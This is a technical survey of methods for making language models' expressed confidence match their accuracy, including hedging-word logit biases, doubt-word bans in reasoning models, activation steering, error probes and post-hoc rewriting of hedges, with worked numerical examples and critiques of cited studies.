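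Suppose a model opens its reply with a hedge on 5 per cent of the questions it can answer correctly and 20 per cent of those it can't. The odds of a hedge are then 0.053 and 0.25. A bias of b = 2 multiplies both by 7.39, giving odds of 0.39 and 1.85, or hedging rates of 28 and 65 per cent. The odds are still 4.75 times as high on the questions it can't answer correctly. The table shows other values of b, with the entropy in nats of the choice between hedging and not hedging.

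| Bias | Hedging, known | Hedging, unknown | Difference | Entropy, known | Entropy, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 13% | 40% | 28 points | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 28% | 65% | 37 points | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 74% | 93% | 19 points | 0.57 | 0.25 |

Because the odds ratio stays constant, the bias adds no information about which questions the model can answer. Questions ranked by their probability of a hedge stay in the same order at every b. A moderate bias can still make a single reply more informative. With no bias, this model rarely hedges even when it doesn't know, so most of its guesses look like facts. In this example, a bias of 2 nearly maximizes the difference between the two hedging rates, and at higher values the model hedges on nearly everything.

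The bias also makes the model hedge more of its correct answers. Suppose half the questions are known, and the model is right on 90 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the others. A bias of 2 cuts the share of replies that are wrong but unhedged from 33 to 16 per cent, and raises the share that are right but hedged from 5 to 22 per cent. Hedged replies are now right 48 per cent of the time instead of 42, so a hedge is a slightly weaker sign of error than before. Choosing b sensibly requires measuring these rates on questions with known answers.

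A decoder also applies the bias at every step. If a reply has 20 positions where a hedge would fit, each with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one hedge is 18 per cent without a bias and 76 per cent with a bias of 2. Where a hedge makes no sense, such as in the middle of a person's name, its probability might be one in a million. A bias of 2 is harmless there, but a bias of 10 raises the probability to 2 per cent, so misplaced hedges would regularly disrupt the text.

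The derivation holds only while the preceding text stays the same. In the Kazakhstan example, adding a bias to "perhaps" at one position doesn't change the odds of Astana against Almaty at that position. Once the decoder has written "perhaps", the network computes new logits from a different text, and those odds may rise or fall.

### Why more hedging can mean less entropy

The entropy of the choice between hedging and not hedging changes with b at the rate

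h(1 − h) · log((1 − h) / h)

This is positive when h is below one half and negative when h is above it. So as the bias increases, entropy rises until a hedge becomes the more likely option, then falls. On the unknown questions in the table, entropy is lower at a bias of 2 than at 1. At a bias of 4 it is half its original value, although hedging has risen from 20 to 93 per cent.

For the entropy of the whole next-token distribution, the turning point also depends on how many alternatives each group contains. If E₁ is the entropy among the hedging tokens and E₂ the entropy among the others, the rate becomes

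h(1 − h) · [log((1 − h) / h) + E₁ − E₂]

Suppose the model can continue with one hedging word or any of twenty equally likely alternatives. Then E₁ is 0 and E₂ is 3.0, so entropy peaks when the hedging word has a probability of 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent. If the model already gives that word a probability of 5 per cent, any positive bias on it lowers the entropy.

Someone who measures entropy to check a hedging bias may therefore conclude that the bias made the model more certain. Entropy calibration can also get better or worse as hedging increases.

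### Learning the bias from a reward

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta et al., 2026) replaces the single hand-picked number with a vector δ that gives every token in the vocabulary its own bias. The vector is chosen to increase a reward r, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

They start from the best distribution over complete replies, which has the highest average reward minus a penalty λ times its KL divergence from the original model. This distribution gives each reply its original probability times exp(r/λ), rescaled to sum to 1. To produce it one token at a time, the decoder has to add log Z(s, v) to the logit of token v, where s is the prompt and the text so far, and

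Z(s, v) = average of exp(r/λ) when v comes next and the original model writes the rest

This correction depends on s, while a fixed vector does not. The two agree only if

log Z(s, v) = δ(v) + c(s)

for every text s that can arise. The term c(s) shifts all logits equally, so the softmax ignores it. In words, the ideal correction must favour the same tokens by the same amounts everywhere.

Hedging violates this condition whenever the reward depends on hedging at the right time. Suppose that after a question the model can answer, the average of exp(r/λ) is 1 if "perhaps" comes next and 2 if the answer does. After a question it can't answer, the average is 2 for "perhaps" and 1 for an answer. The ideal correction lowers the log-odds of a hedge by 0.69 in the first case and raises them by as much in the second. If both kinds of question are equally common, the average over all questions is 1.5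 for both tokens, so the learned bias is zero. Doing better would require a correction that varies with the model's uncertainty.

To estimate the vector, Cohen and colleagues generate replies with the unmodified model, score them and sample positions from each. Each time token v appears at a sampled position, they add exp(r/λ), divided by the probability the model gave v there, to v's total. The division compensates for how seldom the model picks some tokens. They then take the logarithm of each total, adding a small constant first so that a total of zero doesn't produce a bias of minus infinity. The procedure needs only replies, rewards and token probabilities, but the estimates for rare tokens are noisy because, for equal rewards, one appearance of a token with a probability of 0.001 adds as much as a thousand appearances of a near-certain one.

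They also prove a lower bound on the improvement in average reward:

improvement ≥ (V/R)(1 − exp(−R/λ)) − R · ε · √(T/8)

Here R is the range of the reward, V its average variance under the original model, T the number of tokens, and ε the largest distance between the ideal correction and the fixed vector. The bound is too weak to be much use in practice, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments. For a right-or-wrong reward, R is 1 and V is at most 0.25. With replies of 1,000 tokens, the bound then guarantees an improvement only if ε is below about 0.022, but ε is 0.49 in the example with "perhaps".

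With accuracy as the reward, the learned vector raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on 5,000 competition problems in the MATH benchmark from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent. On 45 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, the score rose from 22.2 to 28.9 per cent, but this is a difference of only three correct answers (13 instead of 10). Sorting the tokens into 32 groups of similar-looking strings and giving each group a single bias hardly helped, which suggests that the gains depended on particular tokens.

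The accuracy vector mostly promoted layout tokens, mathematical delimiters, digits, opening phrases of solutions and a string that ends the reply. It suppressed tutorial-style writing and restatements of the question. The grader counted any answer it couldn't extract as wrong, so part of the gain may come from answers that were easier to extract rather than from better mathematics.

When the reward was brevity, a fixed vector shortened average replies on MATH by 5 per cent for Gemma-2-9B and 8 per cent for Llama, but left their length unchanged for Qwen3-4B. Small adapters trained by reinforcement learning shortened replies from all three models far more. Neither reward involved calibration, and Cohen and colleagues measured only accuracy and length. Their results show that a fixed vector can change general writing habits, which fits the theory, but they are not evidence that it can make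 a model hedge when it should.

### Banning doubt words during reasoning

In models that reason at length before answering, words of doubt such as "wait" or "hmm" often come just before the model checks an earlier step, so biasing these words can change the answer as well as the tone.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that doubt helps only once the model has written it down, because each new token depends on the text so far. This is somewhat overstated, since a transformer also uses the stored activations of earlier tokens, and a doubt it never wrote could still influence later steps. The paper's experiments don't depend on written doubt being the only kind that helps.

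They used GPT-5 to find the words that most often accompanied doubt in the reasoning of four models, and settled on nine: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might" and "check". "Wait" appeared in 73 per cent of the cases and "maybe" in 33 per cent. They then gave all nine a bias of −100 in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, which made the words practically impossible to generate. DeepSeek made these models by fine-tuning Qwen models on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. Performance, averaged over eight attempts per problem, fell by around 10 per cent.

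The ban partly failed. The models wrote "hold on" for "wait", "no, that's not quite right" for "hmm", "it's possible that" for "maybe", and "let me verify" for "let me check". Such substitutions are likely because banning a word raises the probability of every other word. Suppose the next word is "Wait" with probability 0.60, "So" with 0.30, "But" with 0.08 and "Hold" with 0.02. Removing "Wait" leaves a total of 0.40, so the other three rise to 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Each becomes two and a half times as likely without any change in the network.

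To prevent such substitutions, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on 800 correct solutions that the models themselves had written under an instruction to express no doubt. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition fell from 80 to 43 per cent. But the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, which almost never expresses doubt about its own steps, also fell, from 16.7 to 3.3 per cent, so some of the damage may come from the fine-tuning itself. A control group trained on ordinary solutions would have shown how much.

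Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their method, NoWait, bans a longer list of words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check" as well as ordinary words such as "but", "however", "another" and "now". The table shows percentage accuracy on three mathematics competitions, averaged over five runs, and the range of reductions in length.

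| Model | AMC 2023, before → after | AIME 2024, before → after | AIME 2025, before → after | Shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 16–31% |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23–29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 13–16% |

Five runs on 30 AIME problems make 150 attempts, so a change of 2 points is three attempts. The table therefore supports the claim that these models kept their accuracy while writing less, but not that the ban made them better at mathematics. Some gains may also come from the limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt, because Wang and colleagues counted an attempt as wrong if it reached the limit before the reasoning ended, which penalises long reasoning. The ban reduced accuracy more on some tasks with images. For Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, accuracy on the EMMA-mini benchmark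 fell from 34.8 to 27.5 per cent as the replies became 60 per cent shorter.

### Why the results of bans differ

The most likely reason is that the models learned to reason in different ways. Wang and colleagues got their main results with models trained by reinforcement learning, while Kim and colleagues banned words in distilled models. When Wang and colleagues banned the words in three smaller, distilled Qwen3 models, accuracy fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. A distilled model has learned to imitate text in which "wait" introduces a check, so it may have no other reliable way to start one. But the distilled models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the comparison model had 32 billion, so size could also explain part of the difference.

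The results of Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, only partly support this account. They identified the words that were more probable at the start of a paragraph in wrong attempts than in right ones, and suppressed the five most strongly associated with wrong attempts for each model. Average accuracy over AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH fell from 81.0 to 77.3 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, a change in the same direction as Kim and colleagues found. But accuracy rose from 70.2 to 71.2 per cent for s1.1-32B, which was trained on only about 1,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Distillation alone therefore doesn't make a model dependent on doubt words.

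QwQ-32B lost 4.6 points in the same experiment. This seems to contradict NoWait's result for that model, but the two experiments banned different words. For QwQ-32B, Hwang and colleagues banned "this", "if", "in", "the" and "alternatively", and only "alternatively" expresses anything like doubt. Banning a word as common as "the" may hurt performance for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

All three studies measured whether the models solved problems, but none tested whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy after the ban. Their results therefore don't show how the ban affected calibration. If a ban left accuracy at 70 per cent but removed every warning from the wrong answers, it would count as a success in these experiments. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* found that removing words can also improve calibration in some cases.

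### Inserting doubt

Kim and colleagues also tested adding expressions of doubt. They took wrong attempts by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems and cut each one off after 20, 50, 80 or 90 per cent of its length. At the cut they inserted either nothing or a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", then had the model continue four times. Inserting doubt recovered about 15 per cent of the failed attempts. Phrases that expressed doubt without asking for a check also worked.

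Some attempts recovered without the phrase, because restarting from an early cut can avoid the mistake by luck. At the 90 per cent cut, almost none recovered without it, and the phrase made the clearest difference. The experiment included only wrong attempts, so it could not measure how often the phrase would make a correct attempt go wrong.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, measured both effects. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answer 500 MATH problems many times during training, then repeated each attempt with a sentence telling it to reconsider. Over 320,000 pairs of attempts, accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The cue turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones.

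About 23 per cent of the wrong answers became right, and about 23 per cent of the right answers became wrong. Accuracy rose because the model had more wrong answers to begin with. At the same rates, a model that was right 80 per cent of the time would lose about 14 percentage points. A stronger model would probably change fewer of its right answers to wrong ones, but inserting doubt everywhere is still risky. The gains were larger where entropy was high, so it may be better to insert doubt selectively. On cryptic crosswords, the gain was only 0.45 points.

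### Whether doubt words track errors and confidence

A bias on hedging words can only amplify a distinction that the model already makes, so it matters how closely the model's spontaneous doubts match its errors. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge doubts that four reasoning models expressed with no visible error to prompt them. On average, only 24 per cent of these doubts concerned reasoning that was wrong. The figure ranged from 37 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation to 16 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

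This result is hard to interpret without the error rate at steps the model did not question. If 10 per cent of those steps were wrong, a doubt would be a useful warning, but if 30 per cent were wrong, it would be mildly reassuring. Kim and colleagues also found more doubt words in smaller models and on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation wrote "wait" 75 per cent more often than the 14-billion one. Smaller models also wrote longer solutions, so some of the difference between models reflects length.

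Wrong attempts do tend to express more doubt overall than right ones. In Hwang and colleagues' data, the DeepSeek distillation gave "Wait" an average probability of 26 per cent at the start of a paragraph in wrong attempts and 15 per cent in right ones. Hard problems could cause both the doubt and the failure. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro controlled for this by comparing attempts at the same problem. On MATH, an attempt was about 8 percentage points less likely to be right if the 1.5-billion-parameter model changed its approach midway. On crosswords, they found no clear effect.

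The relation to entropy was less consistent. Such changes of approach were more common at high entropy on crosswords but less common at high entropy on mathematics. So a word like "wait" cannot serve as a general substitute for a measure of the model's uncertainty.

Hwang and colleagues report a much closer link with stated confidence. Across four models, stated confidence had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 with the difference between the probabilities of words typical of right attempts and words typical of wrong ones. However, the rank correlations were exactly 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8286, values one would expect from five or six data points, so the researchers probably compared averages over groups of answers with similar stated confidence. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual answers, so these figures are weak evidence of how far a reader can trust the words in a single reply.

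For each model, Liu and Cohan report how much the average confidence behind a hedge such as "perhaps" in a finished answer varies between datasets, and how much it varies between hedges within a dataset. The variation between datasets was larger in 12 of the 13 models. Measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, the two values were 0.18 and 0.16 for GPT-5, and 0.40 and 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

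The dataset a question comes from usually predicts the model's confidence better than the hedge the model chooses. For most models, confidence when using a given marker was also higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. For example, a model may attach "perhaps" to an answer it gives nearly every time on an easy task, but to one that its other samples often contradict on a hard task.

This limits the benefit of favouring particular hedges, such as raising "possibly" more than "probably" to signal greater doubt. Whether a sentence is hedged at all carries more information, since removing unhedged sentences from the comparison weakened the ranking of markers in most models. A fixed bias can change whether a sentence is hedged, but it makes hedging more likely in every context, even for sentences the model would repeat in every sample. The right size of b may also differ between datasets.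 These results come from models instructed to hedge when uncertain. Liu and Cohan measured confidence by agreement among samples, so even a consistent marker could accompany answers that are consistently wrong.

### From words to tokens

A bias acts on individual tokens, but many common hedges, such as "I think" and "as far as I know", consist of several tokens that don't express doubt on their own. Suppose a reply begins with "I" 4 per cent of the time, and "think" follows 30 per cent of the time. A bias of 2 on both tokens raises the probability of opening with "I think" from 1.2 to 18 per cent. It also doubles the probability of other openings with "I", from 2.8 to 5.6 per cent, and makes "think" more likely in sentences such as "Many people think". A program with access to the decoder could raise the probability of "think" only after "I", but an ordinary list of token biases cannot express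 that rule. Bans have the same problem, because forbidding "on" to block "hold on" would also block every other use of "on".

A bias can also miss some forms of a word, because most tokenizers have separate tokens for "perhaps" with and without a leading space, and for "Perhaps" at the start of a sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore searched the vocabulary for every token that contains a listed word, then removed unrelated matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". With their list, the same search would match "know" for "now" and "many" for "any", so a careless filter could do more harm than the ban itself. The search would still miss rare words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens.

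The same token can also express something other than the model's doubt. "May" is a month, "might" can mean strength, and "check" can be a move in chess. In a quotation, "perhaps" expresses the speaker's doubt, so a bias toward it can make a witness who was certain sound unsure. In a summary or translation, the bias can weaken a claim that the original makes outright. These changes can occur even when the user never asked for the model's confidence. Whether a bias also shifts numerical estimates must be tested separately.

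Negation reverses the meaning of these words. "There is no doubt" expresses certainty and "I am not certain" expresses doubt, so raising the probability of "doubt" or lowering that of "certain" can have the opposite of the intended effect. Measuring the result with a simple word count has the same problem, because it would count "no doubt" as an additional hedge. Liu and Cohan avoided this by having a language model extract the markers from each sentence. In a manual check of 300 samples, 97 per cent of the markers it extracted were correct and it missed none.

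## Corrections that depend on the model's own uncertainty

A fixed bias makes hedging more likely on every question. A more selective correction estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong and changes the expressed confidence only as much as that estimate warrants.

The gain can be large if the uncertainty estimate is good. In the earlier example, the model hedged on 5 per cent of known questions and 20 per cent of unknown ones, and no fixed bias could push the two rates more than 37 points apart. Suppose a detector flags 10 per cent of the known questions and 80 per cent of the unknown ones, and the decoder adds a bias of 4 to hedging words only on flagged questions. The hedging rates become 12 and 79 per cent, a difference of 67 points. A detector that flagged both groups equally often would not produce this gain.

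### Probes and steering

Each layer of a network represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, its activation. A probe is a small model that takes an activation h as input and predicts something about the text, such as whether the answer is wrong. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are fitted numbers and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself doesn't change.

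Steering changes an activation h to h + αr during generation, where r is a direction and α sets the strength. Researchers usually find r by averaging the activations in two groups of texts and subtracting one average from the other. If the activations average (3, 1) for doubtful replies and (1, 1) for confident ones, the difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to unit length. Steering with a strength of 1.5 then moves an activation of (1.2, 4) to (2.7, 4).

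Finding a direction for doubt only requires sorting replies by how doubtful they sound, which a second model can do, but training a probe for errors requires answers marked right or wrong. Agreement among repeated samples also gives an estimate of error, without marked answers.

### Steering the wording

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that controls hedging. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score how much doubt each reply expressed, from 0 for a flat statement to 1 for "I don't know". The direction was the average activation on questions whose replies scored 0.9 or more, minus the average on questions whose replies scored 0.05 or less. Adding it made replies express more doubt in all three models they tested, and subtracting it made them express less.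 A direction built without the Llama scores, from the similarity of replies to phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", had the same effect.

The expressed doubt often did not match the spread of meanings, measured as entropy, among ten sampled replies. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open (questions answerable from Wikipedia) and 0.05 on PopQA (questions about entities, many of them obscure). The PopQA figure is low partly because all ten replies were refusals on 31 per cent of the questions. Refusals share one meaning, so their entropy is zero, although they express the greatest possible doubt.

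Their correction sets the steering strength to the gap between the two measures:

α(x) = entropy(x) / log N − doubt(x), limited to the range from 0 to a fixed maximum

Here N is the number of samples, and dividing by log N puts the entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. If ten replies split 5, 3 and 2 among three meanings, the scaled entropy is 0.45. A reply with a doubt score of 0.05 then has a gap of 0.40. Because the gap cannot go below zero, the method can only add doubt. It acts only when a detector trained on marked answers predicts an error.

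The table shows averages over the three datasets, as percentages of all questions. Before the correction, every wrong answer counted as confident.

| Model | Confident and wrong | All wrong answers | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
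| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Ji and colleagues present the method as a way to express degrees of doubt instead of declining to answer. For the smaller Llama model, however, confident errors fell by 10.1 points, of which 6.7 came from refusals and only 3.4 from hedged wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, hedging contributed more than refusals. Correct answers fell by at most about 2 points.

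A control that steered in random directions at the same strength makes the hedging direction's contribution less clear. On TriviaQA, random steering lowered the smaller Llama's confident errors from 23.3 to 20.1 per cent, while the hedging direction lowered them to 19.0. Most of the gain on that dataset therefore came from disturbing the model whenever the detector predicted an error. On NQ-Open and PopQA, random steering achieved only 36 and 40 per cent of the hedging direction's reduction, so the choice of direction mattered more.

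Drawing ten extra samples per question takes a lot of compute, so Ji and colleagues also trained probes to predict both measures from the question's last token. With the probes, confident errors fell only to 22.3 per cent on TriviaQA. On PopQA they fell from 33.7 to 29.7 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent with sampling.

### Steering a stated number

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state as a percentage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions explained up to 55 per cent of the variance in accuracy and 85 per cent of the variance in stated confidence on new questions. But the two probes used almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer, so moving an activation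 along one direction would barely change the other probe's prediction.

Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so the two signals look roughly as unrelated as random directions. The result also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar used differences between averages instead of probes, the similarity was 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 if the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But their published prompt asks for the rating before the solution, so written reasoning cannot have affected the rating. The instruction to solve the problem seems a more likely cause.

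Steering confidence in the joint reply also lowered accuracy. Their correction therefore leaves the solution alone and steers only a separate reply that contains the rating:

1. The accuracy probe reads the activation at the end of the question. Its output, after an adjustment fitted on held-out questions, becomes the target confidence.
2. On held-out questions, they measure the average stated confidence at each steering strength from −2 to 2.
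3. For each new question, they choose the strength that would produce the target on average.

For example, Mistral-7B stated an average confidence of 65 per cent on MATH without steering and 51 per cent at a strength of −0.5, so a question with a target of 51 per cent would get that strength. The table gives ECE on MATH in percentage points. SteerConf, an earlier method, combines the ratings from several prompts with instructions to be more or less cautious.

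| Model | Unsteered | SteerConf | Steered to the probe's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

These are reductions by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, a wider range than the 4 to 7 that Miao and Ungar state. But without the ECE of the probe's output as a baseline, one can't tell whether the steering helps. The probe has already produced a calibrated number, which a program could display directly, and the steering makes the model write approximately that number, averaged over 50 replies.

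The probe also reads the activation before the model answers, so its confidence applies to the question rather than to a particular answer. If a model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, the ideal confidence is 60 per cent for all 50, including the 20 wrong ones. Such a confidence score is useful for deciding which questions to pass to a person, but less useful for deciding whether to trust a given answer.

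### Acting only on suspicious answers

In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervene after the model has written its answer. Their models solved maths problems and filled in a form with fields for the reasoning, the answer and whether they were confident ("yes" or "no"). Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote "yes" 97.5 per cent of the time, so the confidence field was almost useless.

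Their method, Probe-Conditioned Head Intervention (PCHI), acts on the tokens between the answer and the "yes" or "no". A probe estimates the probability p that a confident answer is wrong. If p is at least 0.5, the method rescales the outputs of attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, in the next four layers. Each head's output is multiplied by

1 + (g − 1) · p

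where g is a number learned for that head. With g = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the factor is 0.28, so the head loses most of its influence. If p is below 0.5, nothing changes. Training chooses the values of g to push wrong answers towards "no" while preserving most of the margin for "yes" on right ones. The tokens between the answer and the verdict are always the same, so the program can supply them, and the intervention cannot alter the answer.

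The table shows the results in per cent. The last two columns give the shares of wrong and right "yes" answers that changed to "no".

| Model and place of intervention | ECE | AUROC | Wrong, changed | Right, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 21.9 | 66.5 | | |
| Qwen3-4B, last token before the verdict | 11.7 | 90.3 | 82.2 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, the five tokens before that | 9.2 | 91.1 | 63.3 | 5.1 |
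| Gemma3-4B, none | 26.3 | 76.8 | | |
| Gemma3-4B, last token before the verdict | 16.9 | 81.7 | 52.5 | 11.6 |
| Gemma3-4B, the five tokens before that | 23.6 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 0.7 |

The abstract lists the 82.2 per cent from one setting alongside the ECE of 9.2 and the damage of 5.1 per cent from the other, so someone reading it quickly would think each setting performs better than it does.

The rise in AUROC is the clearest evidence among these studies that a conditional correction can do more than a fixed one. A fixed bias on "no" could improve ECE but would leave AUROC at 66.5.

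Suppose 100 answers carry a "yes" and 75 of them are right. At Qwen's rates for the last token, about 71 would keep their "yes", and 94 per cent of those would be right. Of the 29 answers that change to "no", about 8 would be right.

Ordinary steering at the same layer changed only 0.1 per cent of Qwen's wrong verdicts, but this baseline may have been too weak. Li and colleagues added a vector of length at most 8, whereas Miao and Ungar scaled theirs to the average length of the activations. Ji and colleagues had already found that a Qwen model responded less to steering because its activations are longer. As with the previous method, no baseline reports the probe's score directly.

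### Correcting the probabilities directly

A probe that predicts a model's errors can be used to correct its output probabilities directly, without changing its activations. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) does this for multiple-choice questions. The probe uses the activations for each option j to predict its residual, which is 1 − pⱼ if the option is correct and −pⱼ if it isn't, where pⱼ is the model's probability for that option. The method subtracts the average predicted residual from each prediction, adds the results to the probabilities, replaces any negative values with zero and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

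Suppose options A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the predicted residuals are −0.30, 0.20 and −0.05. Subtracting the residuals' average, −0.05, from each gives corrections of −0.25, 0.25 and 0. Adding these to the probabilities gives 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, so B replaces A as the answer, which no change of temperature could achieve.

Miao and colleagues trained one probe on 8,400 MMLU questions and another on 8,000 questions about common sense and reading comprehension. Across three models with about 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of 10 per cent and ECE fell by an average of 50 per cent. On four other benchmarks, with no retraining, accuracy rose by an average of 14 per cent and ECE fell by 49 per cent. The best layers for correction were in the middle of the network, and correcting from the earliest ones reduced accuracy.

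The baselines were few-shot prompting and three methods based on steering, prompting or probing. They did not include a temperature fitted to the same labelled questions, which might have achieved much of the improvement in ECE. The method also improved accuracy, which a fitted temperature could not have done, so the probe adds information. The method needs a fixed list of options and a separate run of the model for each option.

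### Whether the gain survives ordinary calibration

A method that only lowers an overconfident model's confidence can improve calibration over the raw model but do no better than a fitted temperature. A fair test applies the same post-hoc map to the scores with and without the method, then compares the results.

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, tested whether uniform steering affects models more on ambiguous questions. They built steering directions from 907 pairs of sentences, such as "John and Anna are married" and the same sentence with "to each other" added. They then steered seven models towards ambiguity, each by the same amount on every question, hoping for a stronger effect on the ambiguous ones. The models' judgements of ambiguity did shift more on those questions, though the effect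 was weak.

Before any further calibration, steering gave modest and irregular gains. On AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions, it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's smoothed ECE from 0.543 to 0.458, but F1, a measure of answer quality, also fell from 0.554 to 0.504. Steering towards ambiguity beat steering in most of 20 random directions, but only in some settings.

They then fitted four standard post-hoc calibration maps, including temperature scaling, to the scores with and without steering. Their main metric, AUC-EURO, measures how useful a confidence score is for deciding whether to act on an answer. After this calibration, steering kept its advantage on this metric for only one of the seven models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

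Nikas and colleagues obtained much better results with DART, a fine-tuning method that penalises changes to the activations outside the ambiguity directions. DART lowered the smoothed ECE on AmbigQA to 0.090, but fine-tuning without the penalty already reached 0.127. Unlike decoding-time methods, DART also changes the model's weights.

One example from the paper shows how steering can produce doubt without a reason for it. Asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, the steered model called the question slightly ambiguous and justified this by inventing a fifteenth Dalai Lama, supposedly chosen in 2011. It still gave the right year but lowered its confidence from 5 to 4 out of 5.

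PCHI's improvement in AUROC would hold up under this kind of test, because an order-preserving map cannot raise the AUROC of the original scores. The improvements in ECE that Miao and Ungar report might not.

### Rewriting the finished text

Someone with a well-calibrated score can also put it into words without touching the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (RALC) does this after the reply is complete. In the Kazakhstan example, it would start from the Beta distribution with parameters 42 and 8, whose mean is 0.84, and correct the mean with a map fitted to labelled answers:

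μ′ = σ(w · log(μ / (1 − μ)) + b)

If the fit gives w = 0.8 and b = −0.6, the confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.67. The method keeps the sum of the two parameters (the concentration) at 50, so the corrected parameters are about 33.7 and 16.3.

To convey this value in words, RALC uses a list of hedging expressions, each with its own Beta distribution. To build the list, one language model inserts each expression into unverifiable statements, and several others rate how confident the results sound. RALC picks the expressions whose distributions are closest to the target, and a language model rewrites the reply with them. For example, "It is Astana" might become "It is probably Astana".

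Rewriting the answer after the model has generated it avoids several problems of a logit bias. The editor can use phrases of several words and place them where they fit, and its changes don't affect the tokens the model generates. In tests on five models and three question-answering datasets, RALC improved calibration by up to 58 per cent on the kind of data used for fitting. It improved a measure of readers' surprise at learning the truth by up to 66 per cent.

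The readers in these tests were language models, and a panel of language models also rated the hedges in the list. The results therefore show that the pipeline conveys a score to language models, but people may interpret "probably" differently. The fitted map keeps answers in the same order as long as w is positive, so the rewritten hedges can't separate right from wrong answers any better than the original score did.

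### When the estimate is wrong too

Ji and colleagues give an example of a confident falsehood that their method cannot correct. Asked "What is a third divided by a half?", Llama 3.1 divided 3 by 0.5 and answered 6 instead of two-thirds. All ten sampled replies fell into a single group, although some broke off before reaching a result. The entropy was therefore zero, so the gap between entropy and expressed doubt could not be positive, and the steering strength was zero.

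The other methods would do no better if their estimates were equally wrong. Suppose a probe puts the chance of an error at 5 per cent. PCHI would leave every attention head unchanged. Miao and Ungar's method would aim for a stated confidence of 95 per cent, so if the model's original stated confidence was 80 per cent, the correction would make it more overconfident. CORAL would also increase overconfidence on a multiple-choice version if its probe predicted a positive residual for the wrong option. If all ten samples agreed, RALC would start from a mean of almost exactly 1. Even a strong correction with w = 0.2 and b = 0 would leave it at 0.96, and the editor would look for a phrase conveying near-certainty.

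Agreement among samples cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time. A probe trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect can help with some of these errors, because it may learn that certain activations often accompany them. This works only if similar errors appear in the training data. Even on new problems from the same collection, PCHI at the last token left unchanged 18 per cent of Qwen's confident errors and 47 per cent of Gemma's.

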